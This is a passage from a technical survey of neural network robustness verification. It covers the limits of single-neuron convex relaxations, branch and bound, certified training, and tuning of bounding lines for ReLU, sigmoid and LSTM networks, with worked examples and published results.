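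Müller and colleagues warn that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer overstated its ranges by a quarter, as the bound on x₇ does, the ranges after ten layers would be about nine times too wide. Joint relaxation reduces the error each layer adds, but the verifier still computes its bounds recursively, so the remaining error accumulates.

The loss at unstable neurons is harder to remove, because a joint relaxation is still convex and the set of values it has to cover may not be. In the example network, the reachable pairs (x₅, x₆) happen to form a convex set, but Mao and colleagues construct a case where they do not. A single input x runs from −1 to 1 and feeds two neurons with pre-activations x + 1 and x. As x increases, their outputs follow a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Any convex set containing this bent path also contains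 (1, 1/2), which the network never produces. If the next layers compute |u − 1| + |v − 1/2| from the outputs u and v, the result is at least 1/2 everywhere on the path but 0 at the spurious point. So no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can prove a minimum above 0, however many neurons it treats jointly.

Splitting on the sign of x solves this problem because each half of the path is straight. Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxation with branch and bound for this reason. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that splitting a neuron removes its individual relaxation error.

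### Failed proofs, smaller radii and more splits

The most direct consequence for users is that the verifier fails to prove some true properties. Shmuel and Katz give an example with two inputs, a layer of three absolute-value functions and a layer of two ReLUs, where the property to prove is that the output is never negative. DeepPoly's separate bounds give a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which is too low to prove the property. Adding joint inequalities for the two ReLUs raises the lower bound to 0.1, which proves it. Both bounds are far below the network's actual minimum of 16.1, but any lower bound of zero or more is enough for the proof.

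Users often want to know the largest change to the input that a network can provably withstand. Verifiers usually search for this certified radius by trying boxes of different sizes, and loose bounds make the radius they find too small. Suppose the input box of the example network is [−r, r] in each direction. The network has no biases up to x₇, so its bounds are proportional to r: separate bounds give x₇ ≤ 5r and the joint inequality gives x₇ ≤ 4r. If the property is x₇ ≤ 4, separate bounds certify a radius of 0.8, although the true radius is 1. In 2019, Salman and colleagues found that some image classifiers had much larger gaps between the certified radius and the smallest change with which an attack succeeded.

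A complete verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting, but it then pays in computing time. In the example network, one split on the sign of x₃ is sufficient, even with separate triangles:

- If x₃ ≤ 0, then x₅ = 0, so x₇ = 2x₆ ≤ x₄ + 2 ≤ 4.
- If x₃ ≥ 0, then x₅ = x₃, so x₇ ≤ x₃ + x₄ + 2 = 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.

The joint inequality makes this split unnecessary. It may avoid more splits if the verifier would have chosen the wrong neuron. For example, splitting on x₄ first does not help, because the case x₄ ≥ 0 still allows x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2 together, and its bound remains 5.

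The number of splits can grow quickly. A network can find the largest of d numbers by comparing two at a time, with one ReLU per comparison. Mao and colleagues show that, for inputs between 0 and 1, branch and bound with DeepPoly's relaxation can need 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases to obtain exact bounds, or 524,288 cases for 20 numbers. A joint relaxation needs only one case. But the larger count assumes the worst order of splits. If the verifier splits the last comparison first, one of the two cases leaves the output equal to a single input, whose upper bound of 1 is already exact. Repeating this for the other case gives d cases in total.

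Shmuel and Katz also measured the effect on a complete verifier, Marabou. They gave it 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, with a time limit of nearly four hours each. Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly's bounds alone, and 301 when the researchers strengthened the initial bounds, before any splitting, with joint inequalities for sets of two or three neurons. To select the neurons, they adapted a rule for choosing splits, reasoning that separate bounds are weak at neurons worth splitting. The joint inequalities may not account for all 99 additional solutions, because the strengthened version also used linear programs to tighten the initial bounds and DeepPoly does not. On dozens of easier queries, Marabou was faster without the extra step.

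## The limit on single-neuron relaxations and its size in practice

In the example network, relaxing each neuron separately cannot prove a bound tighter than x₇ ≤ 5. Salman and colleagues prove that every network and input region has a limit of this kind. It applies to all verifiers that use such relaxations and do not split cases, including some that seem exempt.

### Three problems with one value

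Their framework starts from the exact problem of minimising a linear function of the last layer's post-activations, subject to the affine equations, the activation equations y = σ(x) and an interval for each pre-activation. A relaxation replaces each activation equation with g(x) ≤ y ≤ h(x), where g is convex, h is concave, and g ≤ σ ≤ h on the interval. The tightest relaxation uses the largest such g and the smallest such h, which for a ReLU gives the triangle. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly use looser functions, so with the same intervals none of them can give a tighter bound than this relaxation.

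Other verifiers solve a dual problem. They remove equations such as x₃ = x₁ + x₂ from the constraints and add each equation's violation, times a fixed number called a multiplier, to the objective. The values the network actually produces satisfy every equation, so the added terms are zero for them, and the optimum of the new problem is a valid bound for any choice of multipliers. The verifier then searches for the multipliers that give the tightest bound. In 2018, Wong and Kolter did this for a problem already relaxed with triangles, and Dvijotham and colleagues did it for the original problem, with the exact activation functions. Salman and colleagues prove that the tightest single-neuron relaxation, its dual and the dual of the original problem all have the same optimal value, the single-neuron convex barrier. Keeping the exact activation functions in the dual therefore does not improve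 the best possible bound.

The example network shows why. Take 1/2 as the multiplier for x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and 1 for x₄ = x₁ − x₂. The problem is then to maximise

x₅ + 2x₆ + ½(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) + (x₁ − x₂ − x₄),

where x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄) exactly. Collecting the terms for each neuron gives

[max(0, x₃) − x₃/2] + [2·max(0, x₄) − x₄] + [3x₁/2 − x₂/2].

The brackets have no variables in common, so each reaches its maximum independently of the others. The maxima are 1, 2 and 2, so the bound is again 5. No other multipliers give a smaller bound. If the multipliers are a and b instead of 1/2 and 1, the first bracket equals 2a at x₃ = −2 and 2 − 2a at x₃ = 2, so its maximum is at least 1. The second equals 4 − 2b at x₄ = 2, and the third equals 2b at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so their maxima sum to at least 4. The total is therefore at least 5.

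The exact activation functions bring no advantage because the problem separates into brackets. A neuron's bracket is a linear function of a single pair, such as (x₃, x₅), so its maximum over the graph of the ReLU is the same as over the triangle. This holds for any multipliers the verifier chooses, so the two duals are equal when every ReLU is replaced with its triangle.

The proof also requires strong duality, which means that the dual of the relaxation is as tight as the relaxation itself. Every linear program with an optimum has this property. For activations such as tanh, whose hulls have curved sides, the usual proof of strong duality requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a network may have no such point. For instance, if a ReLU's pre-activation always equals −1 and the verifier's interval for it is [−1, 1], the upper and lower bounds on the output are equal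 at that input, so no output lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues prove strong duality by showing that small changes to the constraints change the optimum by at most a proportional amount. Their result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over groups that do not overlap.

Exact search and branch and bound get past the barrier. Semidefinite relaxations, which link the neurons within a layer, can too, as can relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the affine layer before it. Instead of relaxing activations, some methods bound how fast the output can change with the input, and others add random noise to the input and give guarantees that hold only with high probability. Salman and colleagues remark that none of these alternatives is strictly better than convex relaxation, because each trades off speed and accuracy differently. The barrier also depends on the intervals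 for the pre-activations, so a verifier that obtains narrower intervals by other means can improve on it even with ordinary triangle relaxations.

### The gap on trained networks

The limit would hardly matter in practice if it were very close to the true answer. To check, Salman and colleagues computed it for trained image classifiers. This took the 22 CPU-years mentioned earlier, split into about 100 million jobs that each ran for seconds.

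They compared the results with three other methods. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, finds some harmful changes and so shows that the robust error is at least a certain size. (Robust error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some permitted change.) The exact search of Tjeng and colleagues had a time limit of one hour. The fast method was Wong and Kolter's, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. The table shows some of the results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, in percent:

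| Training | ε | Error on unchanged images | Attack: at least | Exact search: at most | Best single-neuron relaxation: at most | Fast method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Against a relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
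| Against a relaxation | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the true robust error lies between 16.25%, where exact search found counterexamples, and 34.37%. The best single-neuron relaxation proves only that it is at most 61.59%. So for at least 27 in every 100 test images, exact search proved robustness and the best relaxation could not. Solving the relaxation exactly took an enormous amount of computation and closed only 10 of the 37 percentage points between the fast method and exact search. The main practical lesson is that the fast methods were already fairly close to the limit of single-neuron relaxations, and no such relaxation could close most of the remaining gap.

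These figures are from 2019, and a modern complete verifier would settle more images within an hour. But the column for the best relaxation would be the same on any hardware, since it depends only on the networks and the images. De Palma (2026) writes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite years of progress in branch and bound.

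A second experiment measured certified radii. On digits, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius that the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the factor was about 1.5 to 2. Results for one small convolutional digit classifier were typical:

| Training | Fast method | Best single-neuron relaxation | Attack |
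|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Against a relaxation | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |

This evidence is weaker than that in the first table because it comes from only ten images per dataset. The attack also gives only an upper limit on the true radius, so part of the gap may be due to harmful changes that the attack missed. The search for the radius was coarse too, with a tolerance of 5% of the fast method's result, and the whole improvement in the last row is 5%.

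### Training networks to be easy to bound

The barrier matters much less for the network that Wong and Kolter's method trained against its own relaxation. At ε = 0.1, exact search settled every image and found a robust error of 14.45%, while the best single-neuron relaxation gave 17.24%. This network is also more robust than the adversarially trained one, whose true robust error is at least 16.25%, but it misclassifies slightly more unchanged images. Salman and colleagues offer this as a reply to their own result. Developers who want a provably robust network, and are not verifying one that somebody else trained, can choose a network for which the relaxation is accurate.

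This approach is called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, typically

ln(1 + Σ exp(fₖ − f_c)),

where f_c is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over all other classes k. For robustness, the loss should be the worst one that any permitted change to the input can cause, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input that an attack finds, which is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on each difference fₖ − f_c and inserts these bounds into the formula. The result is at least the worst-case loss, so making it small guarantees robustness on the training images.

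Interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation, has worked best in practice for certified training, even though tighter relaxations overstate the loss less. It describes each layer's box by its centre m and its half-widths r, and an affine layer turns these into Wm + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that this calculation is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

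*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two properties besides tightness. The first is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bound. The second is sensitivity, or how irregularly the loss varies with the weights, which affects how easily training gets stuck at a poor solution. The paper also found that modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse.

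A network with one neuron shows how the bound can jump as a weight changes. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is the weight to be trained. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w ≤ 0, DeepPoly's rule of minimising the area selects the lower line y ≥ 0, which gives the correct lower bound of 1. As soon as w is positive, DeepPoly switches to the line y ≥ x + w, and the bound drops to w, just above 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope on either side of w = 0 gives no sign of the jump. Interval arithmetic gives 1 + max(0, w − 1), which is continuous and, in this case, exact.

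Training against intervals lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Half-widths grow with the absolute values of the weights, so keeping the intervals narrow restricts what the network can learn. Wong and Kolter's relaxation had a similar effect in the last row of the first table, which is an extreme case. The relaxation is within half a percentage point of the exact answer, but the network misclassifies 39% of unchanged digits.

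Current methods reduce this cost by making the bounds less strict during training. De Palma describes one, CC-IBP, which computes the loss from a weighted average of two margins:

(1 − α) · (margin under attack) + α · (interval lower bound on the margin).

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. For values in between, the training loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but a complete verifier can check the finished network. De Palma improved the results further by training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. He still finds standard accuracy far from ideal.

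### Whether tighter relaxations help training

Balauca and colleagues tested whether tight relaxations would train well if the loss were smoother. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to the weights, and proved that this average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. They estimated it in two ways. PGPE compares the losses at pairs of opposite random changes and needs no gradients. RGS averages the gradients at a few randomly changed weights, which is up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably robustly, for a small digit classifier at ε = 0.1:

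| Bounds used in training | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and backward substitution only for the output, so its tightness usually lies between the other two. Training with intervals works best with ordinary gradients, but with smoothing, tighter relaxations give better results. The same complete verifier checked all the networks after training, so the differences don't come from checking some of them with looser bounds than others.

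The gain over the best interval result is small in this table but was larger elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, a network with 1.25 million parameters reached 59.34% with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with 56.36% for a leading interval-based method on the same architecture. Such comparisons need care, because *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the claimed advantages of recent training methods shrink considerably when older methods are tuned equally well. Balauca and colleagues did tune the leading interval-based methods extensively for their architectures.

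Tighter relaxations have not replaced intervals in training, for two reasons. DeepPoly's bounds take too long to compute for the largest architecture in common use, which has 17.2 million parameters and reached a certified accuracy of 63.24% with the interval-based method. Intervals also do better when the input can change more. At 8/255, a small network trained on intervals with ordinary gradients had a certified accuracy of 25.72%, compared with 22.19% for DeepPoly with PGPE. PGPE needs no gradients, so it could in principle train against multi-neuron relaxations too, but the tightest relaxation in the experiments was α-CROWN, which still bounds each neuron separately.

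### The maximum of two inputs

Certified training relies on finding a network that single-neuron relaxations can bound well, but for some very simple functions, no network allows exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any finite ReLU network that computes max(p, q), even the triangle relaxation fails to give the exact minimum and maximum of the output on at least one input box. Finding these values requires no verifier, because max(p, q) never decreases when p or q increases, so its extremes lie at two opposite corners of the box.

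The proof assumes that such a network exists and simplifies it until it has only one ReLU:

1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal p = q therefore has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU is either stable or switches phase exactly on the diagonal. The neighbourhood can be made small enough for the verifier's own bounds to identify the stable neurons.
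2. Within this neighbourhood, stable neurons are linear and merge into the affine layers. The inputs to the remaining ReLUs in the first layer are then multiples of z = p − q.
3. Any weighted sum of such ReLUs bends only at z = 0, so it equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. The triangle gives the exact convex hull of this expression, so the replacement cannot make the bounds looser. Applying a ReLU to the expression gives another of the same form, and repeating the step removes one layer after another.
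4. What remains is a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(p − q). The only such network that computes the maximum is q + ReLU(p − q). After shifting and rescaling the neighbourhood to the unit square, the triangle gives it the upper bound of 1.5 calculated earlier, instead of 1. The original network's bounds can be no tighter, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem rules out exact bounds, but the error it guarantees may be small. On a square with sides of length s inside the neighbourhood, the upper bound is too high by s/2, and the neighbourhood may be tiny in a network with many neurons. Baader and colleagues also recall a 2020 result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and on which even interval arithmetic gives the function's range on every box to within that tolerance. Certified training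 could therefore still succeed for functions such as the maximum, although a suitable network may be large and training may not find it.

Single-neuron relaxations can do much more when the network has only one input. Consider |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, and no other ReLU network for |x| allows exact interval bounds on every box either. The triangle relaxation gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is exact. It is also exact for every convex piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, if the network adds up one ReLU per bend with positive weights. Each triangle's lower boundary is the ReLU itself, and its upper boundary meets the ReLU at both ends of the input interval, one of which is where a convex function has its maximum. The maximum of two inputs is convex too, but on the unit square it reaches its highest value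 at p = q = 1, where p − q is in the middle of its interval and the triangle is loosest.

The triangle also gives exact bounds for more networks than DeepPoly does, which leaves more options for training. At each bend, the ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so a function with ten bends has 1,024 networks of this kind, and the triangle gives exact bounds for all of them. If the lower line is always y ≥ 0, only one arrangement has exact bounds. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the triangle can give exact bounds for functions of one variable that are neither convex nor monotone. Relaxing all the ReLUs of a layer jointly is enough to bound every piecewise linear function of one variable exactly, using a network with a single hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations can also give exact bounds for a network that computes the maximum.

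## Choosing single-neuron bounds with the whole network in view

A verifier can improve its bounds without retraining the network by choosing its lines more carefully. CROWN and DeepPoly choose each neuron's lower line from that neuron's interval alone. Later verifiers still use constraints that each involve one neuron, but they tune the free parameters of all the neurons together for the property being verified.

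### Why the smallest area can be the wrong choice

Take again a ReLU with pre-activation x between −1 and 3 and post-activation y, for which CROWN and DeepPoly choose y ≥ x. Suppose the output of the network is y − x/4, where the second term reaches the output through a stable neuron. The true minimum is 0. Substituting a lower line y ≥ αx, with α between 0 and 1, gives (α − 1/4)x, and the bound is the smallest value of this expression on the interval:

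| Lower line | Area between the two lines | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ x | 2 | −0.75 |
| y ≥ 0 | 6 | −0.75 |
| y ≥ x/4 | 5 | 0 |

The line with the smallest area gives an output bound that is off by 0.75, while a line with two and a half times the area gives the exact bound. Area weights the gap equally at every point of the interval, but the output bound depends on the gap at the worst input, which the rest of the network determines. If the output were y − 3x/4, the best slope would be 3/4, so no rule that uses only the interval can choose the best line in both cases.

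### Gradient ascent on the slopes

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, treats the slope α of every unstable neuron as a variable. It starts from slopes chosen by a quick rule and computes the output bound by backward substitution. The whole calculation consists of matrix products and a closed formula at the input, so standard machine learning software can also compute how the bound changes with each slope. α-CROWN moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that raises the lower bound, resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, and repeats. (The formula in the paper minimises over the slopes where it should maximise.)

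In the example, the search starts at α = 1, where the worst input is x = −1. At that input, (α − 1/4)x changes by −1 per unit of α, so lowering α raises the bound. With steps of 0.25, α falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25, and the bound rises from −0.75 to −0.5, −0.25 and then 0. If a step took α below 0.25, the worst input would switch to x = 3 and the next step would raise α.

Every slope the search tries gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps. If the search gets stuck, the bound is less precise but still sound. A linear programming solver that works on the original problem does not guarantee a valid bound if it stops early, because its intermediate solutions lie on the wrong side of the optimum.

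With the same pre-activation intervals, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program with full triangles. Adding 1 − α times the inequality y ≥ 0 to α times the inequality y ≥ x gives y ≥ αx, so each slope mixes the triangle's two lower sides. By linear programming duality, some mixture of the constraints proves the program's optimum, and Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the program. In the example, the best mixture is three parts y ≥ 0 to one part y ≥ x. Tuning the slopes recovers the benefit of both lower sides without the exponential number of expressions that substituting each in turn would produce.

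### Tuning the intermediate intervals

Xu and colleagues also report that their bounds can be tighter than those from a linear program. This is possible because a verifier has to fix every interval [l, u] before writing the linear program. If l and u were variables, the triangle's upper side would multiply them by other variables, and the program would no longer be linear. In α-CROWN, the intervals come from substitution and depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A gradient step on those slopes can therefore narrow an interval, which shrinks the triangle built on it and tightens the output bound.

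In the earlier network with inputs x₁ and x₂, CROWN's lower lines, y ≥ x for both hidden neurons, put x₇ between −4 and 5, so the next neuron, x₉ = max(0, x₇), is treated as unstable. If the property concerns x₉ − x₇, which is always 0, a linear program built on the interval [−4, 5] allows this difference to reach 20/9, at x₇ = 0. If tuning lowers the slopes of both lower lines to 0, the interval becomes [0, 5], the neuron is stable, and substitution gives a difference of exactly 0.

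α-CROWN beats a linear program whose intervals came from an untuned method, so the result does not break the single-neuron limit. The best single-neuron relaxation also solves a linear program for every interval, and tuned substitution can't give narrower intervals than those programs in any layer. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the linear program with the tuned intervals, it was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN. The search is also not certain to find the best slopes once it includes the intervals.

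In 2020, Xu and colleagues estimated that tuning the lines on a GPU was 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program. They used tuning inside branch and bound on image classifiers with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, taking 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later batch of cases. In their ablation, processing many cases at once with untuned lines was slightly slower than an older verifier based on linear programs, because the bounds were too loose. Tuning without batches was 2 to 10 times faster than the older verifier, and tuning with batches was 4.5 to 44 times faster. The timings are dated, but the method, α-CROWN, is still used as the bounding step of the complete verifier α-β-CROWN.

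### Sigmoid and tanh

A ReLU has only one sensible upper line, so a verifier can choose only the lower line. With an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it may be able to choose both. A chord between the ends of the interval is fixed, but a verifier can adjust a tangent by moving the point where it touches the curve. If the interval includes enough of both the upward-bending and downward-bending parts of the curve, the upper and lower lines can both be tangents.

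*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares rules for choosing these lines. It distinguishes tightness at a neuron, measured by something like the area between the lines, from tightness for the network. A choice of lines is tightest for the network if no other choice gives any output a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound.

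In the example, two inputs range over [−1, 1]. One sigmoid neuron receives their sum and another receives their difference, so both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The verifier must prove that seven times one neuron's output, minus the other's output, is positive.

| Lines | Proved range of the output |
|---|---|
| Smallest area at both neurons | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the ends of the interval | 0.177 to 5.817 |
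| Tuned for the output | 0.307 to 5.693 |

The smallest-area lines fail to prove the property, although they lie much closer to the curve for most of the interval. (The coefficients behind the second row are rounded. Exact ones give 0.164 to 5.836, which still proves it.)

The true minimum, 0.334, occurs where the neuron with weight 7 has pre-activation −2 and the other has pre-activation 0. At −2, the sigmoid is 0.119. The tangent at that end is exact there, while the smallest-area line gives 0.064, an error that the weight multiplies by 7. At 0, the sigmoid is 0.5, and the smallest-area line is better, with an upper value of 0.527 against 0.671 for the end tangent. The tuned solution uses the end tangent for the first neuron and the smallest-area line for the second, a combination neither rule would have produced, and gives 7 × 0.119 − 0.527 = 0.307.

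For a network with one hidden layer, finding the best lines is a convex problem, which gradient descent can solve. With more layers, the problem is not convex, because the lines in one layer determine the intervals in the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a fixed rule that is provably best for some deeper networks. Their tool NeWise uses an upper line that is exact at the right end of the interval and a lower line that is exact at the left end. They prove that this choice is tightest for the network if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign.

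In such a network, every neuron reaches its maximum at the same corner of the input box and its minimum at the opposite corner. Lines that are exact at the ends therefore give exact bounds on the output. But running the network on those two corners also gives the range of each output, so the theorem covers a case that hardly needs a verifier. Restricting the weights also limits accuracy. The non-negative networks in the experiments classified about 90% of handwritten digits correctly, but only about 40% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

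On 22 sigmoid networks of this kind, NeWise increased the average certified radius by 2% to 96% over three earlier tools. The larger figure in the abstract, 251%, is for the standard deviation of the radius across images. The tests on networks with unrestricted weights are more informative. NeWise certified the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional networks, but on the 9 fully connected ones its average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet, which use area-based rules. Of those two tools, VeriNet did better on 13 of the same 20 networks and DeepCert on the other 7. These results are from 2022, but it is still true that a rule that ignores the rest of the network does well on some networks and badly on others.

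### Tuning any activation function

SLiR, the shifting method of Kern and colleagues, tunes the bounding lines for any activation f by treating the slope m as the free parameter. The upper line's offset is the largest value of f(x) − mx on the interval. This value changes with m, so the verifier has to find it again for every neuron at every gradient step.

For some functions, a formula is enough to find the largest value, which occurs either at an end of the interval or where the slope of f equals m. For the sigmoid, the second condition becomes σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = m, which has at most two solutions, so the verifier compares at most four points. For other functions, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions before tuning starts. It builds them from a limit on how steep f can be, which guarantees that f never crosses them. During tuning, the verifier only has to check the ends of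 the linear pieces.

Kern and colleagues found that tuning the slopes directly was unstable, partly because many slopes are never worth using. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the useful upper slopes run from 0.105, the tangent at the right end, to 0.204, the line that starts at the left end and touches the curve. These are the two rules from the example above. Any steeper or flatter upper bound lies above one of these lines, so it is looser. SLiR computes the useful range from the convex hull of the graph and passes the tuned parameter through a sigmoid to keep the slope inside it. Without this restriction, the number of verified images fell from 32 to 25 for the LogLog activation and from 86 to 79 for LiSHT.

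The table shows how many of 100 digit images each method verified before and after 20 gradient steps per bound. The sigmoid and tanh networks are fully connected, and the others are convolutional. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Activation | α-CROWN, before | α-CROWN, after | SLiR, before | SLiR, after | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
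| Sigmoid | 27 | 33 | 29 | 33 | – |
| Tanh | 10 | 20 | 16 | 21 | – |
| GELU | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 92 |
| Swish | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Mish | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 | 95 |

For sigmoid and tanh, where α-CROWN has good formulas, the two methods perform almost equally well after tuning. They differ greatly mainly when α-CROWN has to break a function into elementary operations and relax each one. For example, LiSHT is x·tanh(x), and a relaxation of the product alone must also cover impossible pairs such as x = 2 with tanh(x) = −0.96. Tuning recovers little of the precision lost this way, so relaxing the function as a whole matters more here than optimizing the relaxation of each part.

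SLiR is usually slower than α-CROWN. For GELU, its tuned runs took 5,794 seconds in total, against 3,488 for α-CROWN. SLiR is faster for Mish, at 6,213 seconds against 16,172, because α-CROWN breaks Mish into many operations, which makes the network deeper. On CIFAR-10, neither method verified more than 28 of 100 images with any activation, and neither verified any with LiSHT.

A verifier can also use several linear pieces per neuron and choose how many each neuron gets by considering the whole network. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, do this for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions during training. For each neuron, they tabulate how the approximation error falls as the number of pieces grows. They then bound the output error by a weighted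 sum of the neurons' errors and distribute a fixed total number of pieces to minimise this sum. This allocation is a version of the knapsack problem. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, the output ranges were consistently narrower than when every neuron had the same number of pieces. The drawback is that the final step needs an exact solver instead of substitution.

### Operations with several inputs

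Some operations have no useful bound in one variable, and max pooling is the simplest example. For p and q between 0 and 1, an upper bound on max(p, q) that depends only on p must allow for q = 1, so it can never be below 1. With both variables, the tightest upper bounds are p + q and 1. Ehlers's relaxation of max pooling uses only p + q, and Salman and colleagues point out that this relaxation is not optimal. For bound propagation, the verifier can use any weighted average of p + q and 1 as its upper plane, and any αp + (1 − α)q with α between 0 and 1 as its lower plane. It can again tune these weights. Treating the maximum as a single operation also lowers the upper bound to 1, from the 1.5 obtained earlier by writing the maximum as q + max(0, p − q) and relaxing the ReLU.

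If pooling windows overlap, relaxing each maximum separately loses information even when the inputs fill a box. Let m₁ = max(a, b, c) and m₂ = max(b, c, d), with all four inputs between 0 and 1. At a = d = 0 and b = c = 1/2, both outputs are 1/2. The separate relaxations also allow m₁ = 1 with m₂ = 1/2, because the upper bound on m₁ is the smaller of a + b + c and 1. The inequality m₁ ≤ m₂ + a always holds and excludes this combination, but separate relaxations can't include it because it involves both outputs. This is why the theorem behind the single-neuron limit leaves out overlapping windows.

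Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, contain products. In the widely used LSTM (long short-term memory) design, a gate σ(x) between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal tanh(y), where x and y are different weighted sums. The graph of σ(x)·tanh(y) is a curved surface over a rectangle, and the verifier needs one plane above it and one below. An earlier verifier, Prover, samples points on the surface, finds the plane with the smallest total vertical distance to them, then shifts it until it is sound.

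Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, consider the solid between the two planes. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the height between the planes at the centre. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises

w · (height at the centre) + (1 − w) · (tilt),

where the tilt adds up how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre, as a substitute for surface area. A search for the best average verification result gave w = 0.674.

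They present the joint choice of the two planes as the main advance over Prover. But each term of this objective and each constraint involves only one plane, so choosing the planes separately would give the same result. Prover also minimises the volume, apart from its sampling. The gain probably comes from the tilt penalty, which allows a larger volume in return for a narrower range of output values. NeWise makes a similar trade-off with its end tangents.

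The gain was large on digit images presented as sequences of four frames. With a maximum change of 0.012, verification accuracy rose from 45% to 83% for an LSTM with one layer and from 25% to 59% for one with three layers, while verification took about 15% to 20% longer. On spoken commands, the gain in accuracy was at most two percentage points.

Both verifiers can also tune their planes. They divide the rectangle into parts, compute a plane for each part, and use gradient descent to find the weighted average that works best for the property. The average is sound as long as each plane is valid on the whole rectangle. With a maximum change of 0.014, dividing the rectangle into two triangles gave about 70% accuracy. Using sixteen rectangles gave 96% but took about three times as long. Once the planes were tuned, it made little difference whether they came from Prover or DeepPrism. Lin and colleagues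 attribute this to the division and the gradient descent, which reduce the effect of the initial choice.

### What tuning cannot change

Tuning selects from constraints that the single-neuron relaxation already implies, and it cannot add one that links two neurons. Consider again the network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. The upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second give an upper bound of

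(x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound is 1. Tuning α to 1/2 reduces it to 1/2, but the true value is 0. Adding the equation y₁ = y₂ would reduce the bound to 0, but single-neuron bounds can't express this equation because it involves both neurons.

Tuning does not change the upper bound of 5 for x₇, because that bound uses only the upper lines, which have no free parameter, and the intervals for x₃ and x₄ are already exact. Sigmoid and tanh neurons have the same limitation, and verifiers can compute joint hulls for them too.

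## Relaxing small groups of neurons together

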